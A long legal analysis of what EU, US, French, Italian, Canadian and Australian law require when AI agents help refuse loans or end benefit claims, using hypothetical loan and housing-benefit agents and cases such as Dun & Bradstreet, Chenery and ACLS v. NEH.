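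I wouldn't expect this conflict to arise often if lenders write good explanations.

The Advocate General expected few clashes with trade secrets, because an explanation can leave out technical detail that an ordinary reader could not follow. For example, telling someone "We counted your monthly transfer to savings as spending" reveals nothing about the model.

### How national courts have applied the judgment

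Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 in a case parallel to CK's, a complaint about a credit agency. It had suspended the proceedings in July 2024 to wait for the CJEU.

PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports that the agency answered the complainant's request in 2018 with three pages. It denied making automated decisions and claimed that it had no specific score for the complainant. The court proceedings revealed that it had sent companies scores in 2016 and 2018 that rated the complainant's credit as very good. The agency also claimed trade secrecy, but it never specified which information was secret and did not submit it to the court despite repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

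A regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, had gone further a month earlier. According to the headnote published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, an explanation of a credit score must cover which inputs affected the score, how, and with what weight. This requirement is closer to the Advocate General's opinion than to the CJEU's judgment. A scoring company can usually look up the weights, but an agent has no comparable list. A lender that had to state the weight of the layoffs article would first have to find a way to measure it.

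The company that calculates a score and the company that uses it can both fail to explain it. The Austrian data protection authority found breaches by a credit agency and by an energy supplier that had used its score, in a decision published by the privacy organisation noyb (2025).

Austria's highest administrative court has since limited who can demand this kind of explanation. In a ruling of 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) considered a credit score that a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had found that a poor score could lead to automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments, but not that this had happened to the complainant. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that court's decision because Article 15(1)(h) applies only if an automated decision was actually made about the person.

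The GDPR requires the information "at least in those cases" where Article 22 applies, which leaves some room for disagreement about other cases. In a March 2025 circular to credit agencies, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), had likewise written that the right exists at least where there is an automated decision. The stricter Austrian reading could be hard on people whom an agent treats worse without telling them. For example, a shopper who never sees the option to pay by invoice may not realise there was a decision to ask about.

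### Would the agent's log be enough?

The GDPR's wording and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment suggest seven criteria for an explanation. The loan agent's raw execution log would do well on the first but badly on most of the others.

1. The explanation must describe what was done in this case, as opposed to what the policy required. A complete log largely meets this criterion, because it records the searches, the handover and the income calculation.
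2. It must identify the personal data that the agent used. The log only partly does so. It shows six months of transactions that the agent read, without separating those that affected the result from those that made no difference.
3. It must explain how the data led to the result. The log fails here, because a list of events does not show what influenced the model. It includes the model's written reasoning, but that may leave out a real influence such as the layoffs article.
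4. It must be concise and easy to understand. The log clearly fails, since the CJEU rejected even a detailed description of every step, and a log is harder to read than a description.
5. It must put the person in a position to respond and contest the decision. The log would probably fail for most applicants. The mistake is there in step 9, but the applicant would have to find it among pages of prompts and tool results.
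6. It must describe the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The log fails because it stops at the refusal. It does not tell the applicant, for example, whether the refusal will affect a later application.
7. It must deal properly with trade secrets and other people's data. An unedited log may contain the supplier's prompts and the names of people who sent the applicant money. The lender should submit disputed material to the authority or court and not simply release or withhold it.

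The log is still the lender's best evidence for an explanation that meets the first three criteria. A regulator checking that explanation would also want the log, though the applicant needs something much shorter.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies to decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, manage workers or determine eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

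The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". A refused loan applicant therefore asks the lender for an explanation, not the company that built the agent. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, explains that the provider's role is to give the deployer the information it needs in the instructions for use.

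Unlike the GDPR's right, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply in the many cases where a person takes a real part. If a loan officer reads the agent's file, examines the sources and agrees with its recommendation, Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply, but Article 86 can. Article 86 is less likely to apply if the officer ignores the agent's figures and reaches an independent conclusion, because the Act's preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output.

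Under Article 86(3), the right to an explanation applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it. Agent Liability EU describes this right and the GDPR right as cumulative, which therefore seems too broad. Where the GDPR already entitles an applicant to the same explanation, Article 86 adds little. For loans, the Consumer Credit Directive may also partly overlap with Article 86.

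The Act does not define "main elements of the decision", and the phrase is hard to apply to an agent's run. On a narrow reading, the main element of the loan refusal is that disposable income was below the guideline, but the applicant could not find the mistake from that fact alone. On a very broad reading, all 12 steps are main elements, and an explanation listing them would be the kind that the CJEU rejected under the GDPR.

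A more useful reading would include any step that could have changed the outcome if it had gone differently, and any point at which a person could have intervened. For the loan, the lender would have to say:

- that the agent compared disposable income of €310 with a guideline of €350;
- that a second agent calculated the €310 from bank statements and counted transfers to savings as spending;
- whether a loan officer reviewed the refusal, and what the officer saw.

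The lender could leave out the credit score if it didn't affect the refusal. The lender should include the layoffs article if it influenced the agent, but may not know whether the article did. This reading fits the preamble, which says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But no court has confirmed this reading, and a deployer could argue that "main" requires less detail.

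### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed parts of the Act's timetable. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

For Annex III systems, the amendment postponed the application of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027. These sections contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and most of the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment does not change its date, so as the text is written, it has applied since 2 August 2026.

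Some summaries could make the postponement seem broader than it is. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) opens by saying that the amendment postpones compliance with the obligations for high-risk systems, but its detailed timeline limits this to Chapter III. German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) warns against assuming a general postponement and advises checking the date of each duty separately.

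There are still two serious arguments that Article 86 has little practical effect yet. The first is that Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is among the postponed rules, so a deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The reply is that Annex III already lists the systems, and that legislators could have explicitly postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

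The second argument is stronger. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if those systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The provision refers to "this Regulation" as a whole, and the Act's definition of operators includes deployers. Read literally, it would exempt a bank that started using a loan agent in October 2026 from Article 86 until the agent was significantly redesigned after 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their designs change.

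But this literal reading would give the August 2026 date almost no effect for Article 86, because the exemption would cover every system in use before December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte describes the exemption more narrowly, as relief from the high-risk obligations. An exemption makes sense for design requirements, which are expensive to apply to an existing system, but a lender can explain a decision without redesigning anything. A court may have to choose between the wording and the more sensible result.

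Some of the rules that support Article 86 are not yet in force. Providers do not have to supply the Act's instructions for use until December 2027, and the Act does not yet require deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is involved. An applicant could therefore have a right to an explanation without knowing that such a system was used. The safest course for a lender is to treat Article 86 as already applicable.

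### California and Australia

California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025. They cover significant decisions about work, housing, education, healthcare and financial services, and businesses already using automated decision-making technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. On request, a business must explain why it used the technology, how the technology's logic applied to the person, and how it used the output to reach the decision.

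These requirements resemble the GDPR's but have larger gaps. The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and a business may withhold trade secrets without first submitting them to a regulator or court. California's privacy statute also exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. These rules may therefore help a job applicant rejected by an agent more than a rejected loan applicant.

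Australia's rule, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, requires much less. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make significant decisions. They must also describe the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and those in which a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. An agent that prepares a loan file for an officer could fall into the second group. But the rule does not require the lender to explain a refusal to the applicant, who would learn only that the lender uses such programs.

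## What credit law requires when an application is refused

California's rules leave out most loan applicants, but federal credit law covers them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), under which Terry Fischl sued GMAC, applies whether a person, a scorecard or an agent made the decision, and so does Regulation B, which implements it. In the EU, a new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation even where Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. Its rules took effect on 20 November 2026.

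### Notice and reasons under Regulation B

A US lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. The duty to explain also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens the terms of one customer's account or refuses to raise a credit limit. US law calls all of these decisions adverse actions, and the letter informing the customer is called an adverse action notice.

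Regulation B requires a lender to state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. It expressly rejects two common answers: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. "Our AI system recommended refusal" would surely fail too, since it tells the applicant even less.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that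 the residence was too short.

This makes the US duty much lighter than the GDPR's in one respect. A lender that refused the loan in the running example would not have to disclose the €310 figure, the €350 guideline or how the second agent sorted transactions. But the notice may contain little more than a list of factors, so it is useless to the applicant if those factors are the wrong ones.

If an agent finishes in minutes, the lender can use the rest of the 30 days to work out which facts mattered. It is less clear when the 30 days start. They run from when the application is complete, meaning the lender has everything it normally considers, but if an agent looks for different things in each run, it is not obvious what it normally considers. A cautious lender would count from the day the applicant submitted the form.

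A lender can also trigger the duty without meaning to. Under the commentary, whether a question about loans counts as an application depends on the lender's response, not on what the customer asked. It becomes an application if the lender evaluates the person's information, decides to decline and tells them so. A customer-service agent can describe general lending policy without triggering the duty, but if it answers "with your bankruptcy, we wouldn't approve a mortgage", the lender has refused credit and owes a notice.

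### Scoring system or judgmental system?

The commentary has separate rules on reasons for a "credit scoring system" and a "judgmental system". Regulation B's definitions, which the CFPB also publishes, describe a scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", it must meet four conditions:

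1. It relies on data comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
3. Its developers built and validated it using accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when necessary.

Any system that falls short of this standard is judgmental. This includes an ordinary agent, because its language model learned from general text rather than by comparing borrowers who repaid with borrowers who did not. Testing the agent on past loans might help it meet the third and fourth conditions, but would not change the data it relies on. A lender that trained a model on its own repayment records would have a better case for meeting the standard, but would still have to show that a system that may give different answers for the same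 file is statistically sound.

A process can be classed as "judgmental" even if no person exercises judgment in it. The classification determines whether a system may use age as a predictive factor. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess some other relevant aspect of creditworthiness. A lender whose agent treats a date of birth as a sign of risk may therefore be discriminating unlawfully, even if its refusal notice is accurate.

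The lender would gain little by arguing that its agent is a scoring system. Its reasons would have to relate only to factors that the system actually scored, and it could not leave out any principal one. The commentary suggests finding these by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose those applicants averaged 25 points for time in their job and 20 for income, and the refused applicant got 10 and 18. The shortfalls are 15 and 2, so time in job is the main reason. An agent awards no points, so the lender cannot make this comparison. The commentary offers no method for judgmental systems, presumably because a lender could ask its loan officer.

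### What the agent "actually reviewed"

Under a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". Regulation B defines "person" to include a corporation, so the sensible reading is that the lender made the decision and reviewed whatever its agent read. This reading also fits the Federal Reserve's text of the commentary, under which the rules cover all methods of credit evaluation. If "person" meant only a human being, a lender whose agent refused a loan without human involvement could give no valid reason, because no human would have reviewed the record.

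The same reading matters when a loan officer approves the refusal from a one-page file. If only the officer's review counted, the lender could claim that it had reviewed only disposable income and leave out the layoffs article. If the lender is the person, the article is still among the things it reviewed.

The requirement rules out a reason based on information the agent never received. For example, a notice citing a recent bankruptcy would be false if no step in the run had returned a record of one. The execution log is good evidence of what information the agent received.

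The log is much weaker evidence of which factors were principal. Six months of bank statements might contain 400 transactions. The agent processed them all, but the refusal may have depended on just six, the monthly transfers to savings. The lender may have to run experiments to find out whether the refusal depended on those transfers or on the article.

If a news article influenced the refusal, the lender's reasons would have to reflect that, even if the article never mentions the applicant and so is arguably not part of the "applicant's record". The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, including any from outside that record.

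The credit score in step 3 adds a complication. When a lender combines scoring with judgment, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and the lender then refuses on judgment, the reasons come from the judgmental stage. If the score falls in a grey band and the lender then refuses on judgment, they come from both. An agent that reads the score along with everything else has no separate stages, so it is unclear which rule applies. A lender that scored applications first, and gave the agent only those that passed, would know.

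A fixed cut-off is simpler. If the lender had told the agent to refuse everyone with less than €350 of disposable income, this would be an automatic denial under the commentary, and the lender would have to disclose that specific factor.

### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB applied these rules to opaque models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model was no defence. It added that software that works out reasons after the decision only approximates the model, so the lender must be able to validate its output, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. The same objection applies to a lender that asks a second language model to read the agent's log and write the reasons.

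In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) said that a lender may not tick the closest reason on the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms if it is not the real reason. In the CFPB's example, an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession. Giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender considered profession a guide to future earnings.

The circular's other example is even closer to what an agent that reads bank statements might do. If a lender cuts a credit line because of where a customer shops, giving "purchasing history" as the reason is probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to identify the type of shop or goods. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and nightclubs.

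Neither circular is current CFPB policy any longer. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the Bureau withdrew 67 documents. The withdrawal may not be final, because the CFPB said it would continue to review the documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of them. The CFPB's stated reason was, in general, a new policy of not issuing guidance.

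The legal effect is limited because the circulars never bound lenders and mostly repeated rules that do not depend on them. The statute requires specific reasons, Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and the commentary requires them to be accurate. Under the appendix with the sample forms, a lender cannot simply tick the closest reason on the form if the actual reason is not listed. None of these provisions makes an exception for complex models.

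Lenders have more room to argue about borderline wording now that the profession example has gone, but their argument still looks weak. Under the same appendix, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references", which is a much finer distinction than the one between profession and income. The withdrawal may matter more for enforcement, if it means the CFPB will bring fewer cases. But state officials and other federal agencies also enforce consumer credit law, and Fischl brought his own lawsuit.

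### Credit scores and facts from the web

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties that depend on where the lender got its information. The strongest ones, in the section of the U.S. Code on users of consumer reports, apply when a refusal rests even partly on a report from a consumer reporting agency such as a credit bureau. The lender must then give the applicant:

- the agency's name, address and telephone number, and a statement that the agency did not make the decision;
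- any credit score the lender used, with the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four;
- notice of the right to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it.

These disclosures do not replace the reasons that ECOA requires, because the key factors explain the applicant's score rather than the refusal. For example, missed payments might be the main factor lowering an applicant's score, even though the agent refused them because their disposable income was too low.

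A credit report can trigger these duties even if it contains nothing bad. According to a 2011 FTC staff report, they also apply when a credit report merely prompts further investigation and that investigation leads to a refusal. This could easily happen with an agent that finds a mediocre score and decides to examine the bank statements more closely. Because the score stays in the agent's context until the end, the lender will rarely be able to rule out that it influenced the decision. The lender should probably make the disclosures whenever its agent fetches a credit report.

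A weaker duty applies to information from anyone else. The FTC's staff give employers, landlords and public records as examples. If such information bears on an applicant's creditworthiness, character or way of life and contributes to a refusal, the lender must tell the applicant that they can ask for "the nature of the information". The applicant has 60 days to ask in writing.

Newspapers seem to belong in the same group. In its *Commentary on the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1990), the FTC wrote that a publisher of public records does not become a reporting agency just because a few subscribers use the records to judge borrowers. A lender that refuses someone because of what it read in such a publication still owes the weaker disclosure. The FTC withdrew this commentary in 2011 as partly obsolete, according to CDIA, the credit reporting industry's trade association, but the staff report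 that replaced it treats public records the same way.

The layoffs article probably falls under this duty if it contributed to the refusal. Although it concerns the employer, the lender would have used it to judge whether the applicant could repay. But the applicant would not learn much, because the lender could answer "reports of layoffs at your employer" without naming the source. If the agent had confused two companies with similar names, the applicant would struggle to discover this without seeing the article. Article 14 of the GDPR is more helpful because it normally requires the lender to say where it obtained personal data.

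The applicant's position would be much better if the same fact came from a reporting agency. The definition of an agency, reprinted in *The Federal Fair Credit Reporting Act*, covers anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, for a fee, to supply others with reports on them. A general search engine probably falls outside it, but a service that compiles a web profile of each applicant and sells it to lenders may well be covered, in which case the applicant could get a copy and dispute it. A lender should determine whether each tool's supplier is a reporting agency before the agent uses the tool, because the agent will treat a fact the same way whoever supplied it.

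### Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's Directive 2023/2225 required member states to pass national rules by 20 November 2025 and to apply them a year later (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Applicants rely on those national rules, so details may differ between countries. The directive covers loans of up to €100,000, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Enhanced consumer protection in loans and distance financial services contracts*.

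In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This threshold is far lower than the GDPR's "solely", so much of the argument about rubber-stamping officers is unnecessary for consumer loans. If an agent helped to assess the application, the applicant would have these rights even if a loan officer had checked every figure and reached an independent conclusion.

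The applicant has a right to human intervention, which the directive defines as the right to:

- obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision;
- express their own view to the lender;
- request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

Because the explanation is part of "human intervention", a text that an agent writes and sends without human involvement may not be enough. The directive does not say this explicitly, but a lender would be safer if an employee took responsibility for the explanation and could answer questions about it. The preamble adds that the explanation should include the "main variables" and that a review need not end in approval. Even after a review, a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely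 to repay.

Under Article 18, an EU lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay and, where relevant, refer them to debt advice. It must also tell them about any automated assessment, their right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Unlike a US lender, it does not have to volunteer its reasons. If it refused because of a search of a credit database, however, Article 19 requires it to disclose the result of the search, the details of the database and the categories of data it took into account.

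The directive also limits what a lender may consider, which may cause more trouble for agents than explaining the decision. Article 18(3) requires relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, with appropriate verification. It excludes sensitive data, such as health data, and information from social networks. An agent that searches the web freely could break these rules by opening the applicant's profile on a social network. A lender may also need to remove sensitive payments from bank statements before the agent reads them. The layoffs article is harder to classify because it could be relevant to the applicant's future income, but a general news report does not verify anything about this applicant's job.

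A truthful explanation could therefore reveal that the lender used information it should not have. That gives lenders an incentive to omit such a factor, which is a good reason to let someone other than the lender inspect the log.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* treats Article 18(8) as the central provision for credit scoring and argues that it displaces Article 86 of the AI Act. This seems right for most consumer loans, but Article 86 could still apply to a loan outside the directive, such as one above the €100,000 limit.

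### What each lender owes in the loan example

The table assumes the same refusal in the US and the EU, with amounts in dollars for the US lender. The EU column covers only the directive, and the applicant may also have GDPR rights.

| | US lender | EU lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the applicant gets reasons | Within 30 days, or on request if the notice offers this | On request |
| What the reasons cover | The principal factors, but not how or why they counted | The logic and risks of the automated assessment and its effect on the decision |
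| Effect of a loan officer's review | The duty remains | The duty remains |
| Credit score | FCRA disclosures if it played any part | Result, database details and data categories if the refusal was based on a database |
| Layoffs article | A stated reason if it was a principal factor; its nature on request if it contributed at all | Part of the explanation if it affected the assessment, though the lender may not have been allowed to use it |
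| Miscounted savings transfer | No express duty to mention it | Probably part of the explanation, because it produced the decisive figure |

If either lender gave "insufficient income" as the reason, it would probably not satisfy US law, even if the article had no effect. The agent compared the guideline with what was left after spending, and the applicant's income may have been adequate. An applicant given that reason would check their payslips and find nothing wrong. If the reason were "disposable income after the spending in your bank statements", they would know to check the transactions, where the mistake is.

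If the article tipped the decision, "insufficient income" would be less accurate, because the real factor would be the risk of the applicant losing their job. The notice would then have the same defect as the one in the CFPB's profession example.

A US notice can state the lender's reasons accurately and still repeat a factual mistake. "Disposable income too low" correctly names the factor the agent considered, although the figure was wrong by 100 a month. Regulation B's notice rules require the lender to describe its reasons truthfully, but the applicant has to discover that a reason rests on a false fact. The EU lender is in a worse position because Article 18(3) requires accurate information about expenses. It probably broke that rule when its agent counted savings as spending, before anyone asked for an explanation. "Insufficient income" would not meet Article 18(8) either, because it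 doesn't explain how the automated assessment reached its result.

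## What administrative law requires of a public body's reasons

A public body has only the powers that legislation gives it, whereas a lender can refuse credit for almost any reason that the law does not forbid. A court reviewing a public body's decision usually starts with the reasons the body gave. The rules on those reasons come mostly from cases about matters such as share dealing, airbags and mobile homes, and courts have only recently begun to consider reasons that a language model wrote.

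In a hypothetical case that illustrates the difficulties, an agency uses an AI agent to review claims for a housing benefit open to people who earn less than €1,200 a month. The agent opens one claimant's documents, including a letter from the employer, and queries a payroll database, which shows a payment of €1,500 in September. In its written reasoning, the agent compares €1,500 with the limit and concludes that the claim should end. It closes the claim and writes to the claimant: "Your claim has ended because your income is above the limit."

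The employer explained in its letter that €600 of the September payment was back pay for July and August. Under the scheme's rules, back pay counts towards the months in which the claimant earned it. The claimant's September income was therefore €900, and the claim should have stayed open. The execution log shows that the agent opened the letter, but the written reasoning does not mention it.

### The grounds an agency gave at the time

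In the US, courts judge a federal agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. The Supreme Court set this rule in SEC v. Chenery Corporation (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during the company's reorganisation. It relied on what it took to be principles of fairness established in earlier court cases, but the Court found that those cases did not support the order. The Commission might have had good policy grounds of its own, but it had not relied on them, so the Court sent the case back. The Commission then reached the same result on its own grounds, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

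If the benefits agency were federal, it could not defend the closure in court by arguing that the claimant's savings were too high, even if that were true.

An agency's grounds must also be adequate. In the State Farm case (1983), a federal agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars without explaining why it did not require airbags alone. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data, explain its decision satisfactorily and not ignore an important aspect of the problem. It also refused to accept explanations that the agency's lawyers first offered in court. In the claimant's case, the employer's letter is an important aspect of the problem, and the agency's stated reason does not address it.

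The reason a public body gives must be genuine as well as sound. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said that the census needed a question about citizenship to help the Justice Department enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that the Secretary had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. The Supreme Court called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back to the department. It treated the case as unusual, since officials often have unstated motives as well as stated ones, and unstated motives alone do not invalidate a decision.

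Many US benefits come from state agencies, which are not covered by the federal statute on agency decisions but are still bound by the Constitution. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before cutting off welfare payments. The decision-maker had to state their reasons and the evidence they relied on, but did not have to write a full legal opinion.

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes do, and courts have added duties in particular cases, as in the football stadium dispute. The usual standard comes from South Bucks District Council v Porter (2004), which concerned a mobile home on Green Belt land. Lord Brown said that reasons can be brief but must be intelligible and adequate, and must show what the decision-maker concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". A challenger must also show that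 the inadequate reasons caused substantial prejudice.

The agency's letter is clear but probably inadequate by this standard, because the claimant cannot tell whether the agency overlooked the employer's letter, disbelieved it or thought that back pay counted in full. Each possibility calls for a different appeal.

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. The CJEU held in the YS case that the article binds the EU's own institutions, so a national benefits office's duty to give reasons comes mainly from national law. When a national body applies EU law, however, Article 47 of the Charter gives people a right to an effective remedy in court, and opaque software can make that right harder to exercise.

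The CJEU relied on Article 47 in Ligue des droits humains (2022), a case about software that checks air passengers against criteria for terrorism and serious crime. The directive required these criteria to be "pre-determined", which the Court held ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights without human review. It added that such systems may make it impossible to understand why a program flagged a passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy.

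This ruling interprets one directive, so it does not ban agents from benefits work. An ordinary agent also does not learn in the sense the Court had in mind, because its underlying model stays the same from one case to the next. But nobody fixes the agent's criteria in advance, because it decides during each run what to look at. The Court's concern about remedies also applies to any system whose operator cannot find out why it flagged someone.

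### Rules written for algorithms

In France, a public authority that relies on an algorithm to make an administrative decision must tell the person so in the decision. On request, the authority must also explain how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters it applied to the person's situation (with their weights, if any), and what operations it carried out. The notice matters because people who do not know that an algorithm was used will not ask for an explanation. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them.

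The agency could answer most of the French questions from the execution log. The question about weights raises the same difficulty as the Bayreuth ruling on credit scores, because the agency could not easily establish whether the employer's letter counted, or how much.

The French Constitutional Council went further in June 2018, ruling that an authority that relies solely on an algorithm must control it, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in terms they can understand, how it was applied to them. The Council therefore barred authorities from deciding individual cases solely with algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval. It also barred them from relying solely on an algorithm whose workings they must keep secret.

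An agent with long-term memory could break this rule even if its model does not change. Suppose the benefits agent saves the note "payroll figures are more reliable than employers' letters" after one case and retrieves it in later ones. The agent now treats claimants differently, and no official has approved the change.

Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, developed similar rules in 2019 in disputes over software that assigned teachers to posts, sometimes far from where they had asked to work. In April it held that the algorithm was in effect an administrative rule, so people must be able to know who wrote it, how it reaches decisions, and what data and priorities it uses, and courts must be able to review it fully. In December the court added that a human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It also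 held that the software suppliers' confidentiality did not justify secrecy, because they had chosen to provide tools for exercising public power. An Italian benefits agency therefore could not withhold its agent's instructions simply because a supplier wrote them.

Canada has a government policy rather than a statute. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal institutions to give people a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made. It applies even if software does only part of the work, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which lists the assessment of benefit applications among its examples. The Directive would therefore still apply to the agency if an official approved each closure. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated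 Decision Making* also proposes that a senior official approve, before launch, a summary of how a system meets the requirements. This would make someone accountable for the system before it is used, but it would not explain any individual case.

### Does a decision need a mind behind it?

All these rules apply only where there is a decision to explain. An Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington, 2018), casts some doubt on whether there is one when software produces the outcome.

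Joseph Pintarich owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. A tax officer typed details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, which the officer had not read, offered to accept $839,115.43 and described this as a payout figure that included interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid the full sum on time. The tax office later claimed it had never decided to waive the interest.

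Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They accepted that the letter naturally read as a full settlement, but held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. Kerr, dissenting, thought a public body should not be able to disown an official letter because of what its officer had privately intended. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The majority thought cases like this were unlikely to arise often, but Kerr was sceptical.

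Under the majority's test, the benefits agent's closure might not be a decision, since no official reached a conclusion about the claim. That would help this claimant, who could argue that the claim was still open. But it would harm a claimant whom an agent had wrongly told that payments would continue, as it harmed Pintarich. The test could also remove the duty to explain wherever the law requires reasons only for a "decision".

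Legislation can avoid this problem. Australia's social security law treats a decision by a computer program under the responsible official's control as that official's own, and Britain's Social Security Act 1998 also allows computers to decide benefit claims. These provisions establish whose decision it is, but they don't supply the reasons for it. If no official considered the claim, a court can find the reasons only in what the software did and recorded.

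Where no such law exists, Kerr's approach seems better suited to agents, because a person who receives an official letter cannot tell whether anyone read it before it went out.

### When a language model writes the reasons

The most detailed ruling on AI-written grounds is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), from a federal court in New York. In April 2025, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) ended more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. One official, Justin Fox, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining DEI. He asked for an explanation in under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of Albany's oldest Dutch colonial house, because the project celebrated historic architecture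 and culture.

Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that officials used to choose which grants to end. The termination letters carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, who did not know ChatGPT had been used and later testified that some of its explanations made no sense. The letter that McMahon reproduces refers to the President's agenda and to an order to eliminate activities that no statute required, but does not mention DEI.

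When the grant holders sued, the government first gave the court 27 documents, which contained no contemporaneous explanation of how anyone had chosen the grants. After the court ordered a further search, the government produced about 3,700 more, including material on the use of ChatGPT. McMahon wrote that without them the court could not have determined whether the stated justifications reflected how the decisions were actually made. A court would be equally unable to determine this if a benefits agency kept only its closing letters.

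McMahon ruled against the government on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority. The ruling did not depend on whether the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious", the test US courts usually apply to an agency's reasons, so it does not settle what AI-written reasons must contain. It does address one likely defence, the government's argument that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that the answers were the government's own, because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers wholesale. A Tech Policy Press commentary on the ruling concludes that language models are tools, and warns agencies against treating them as decision-makers.

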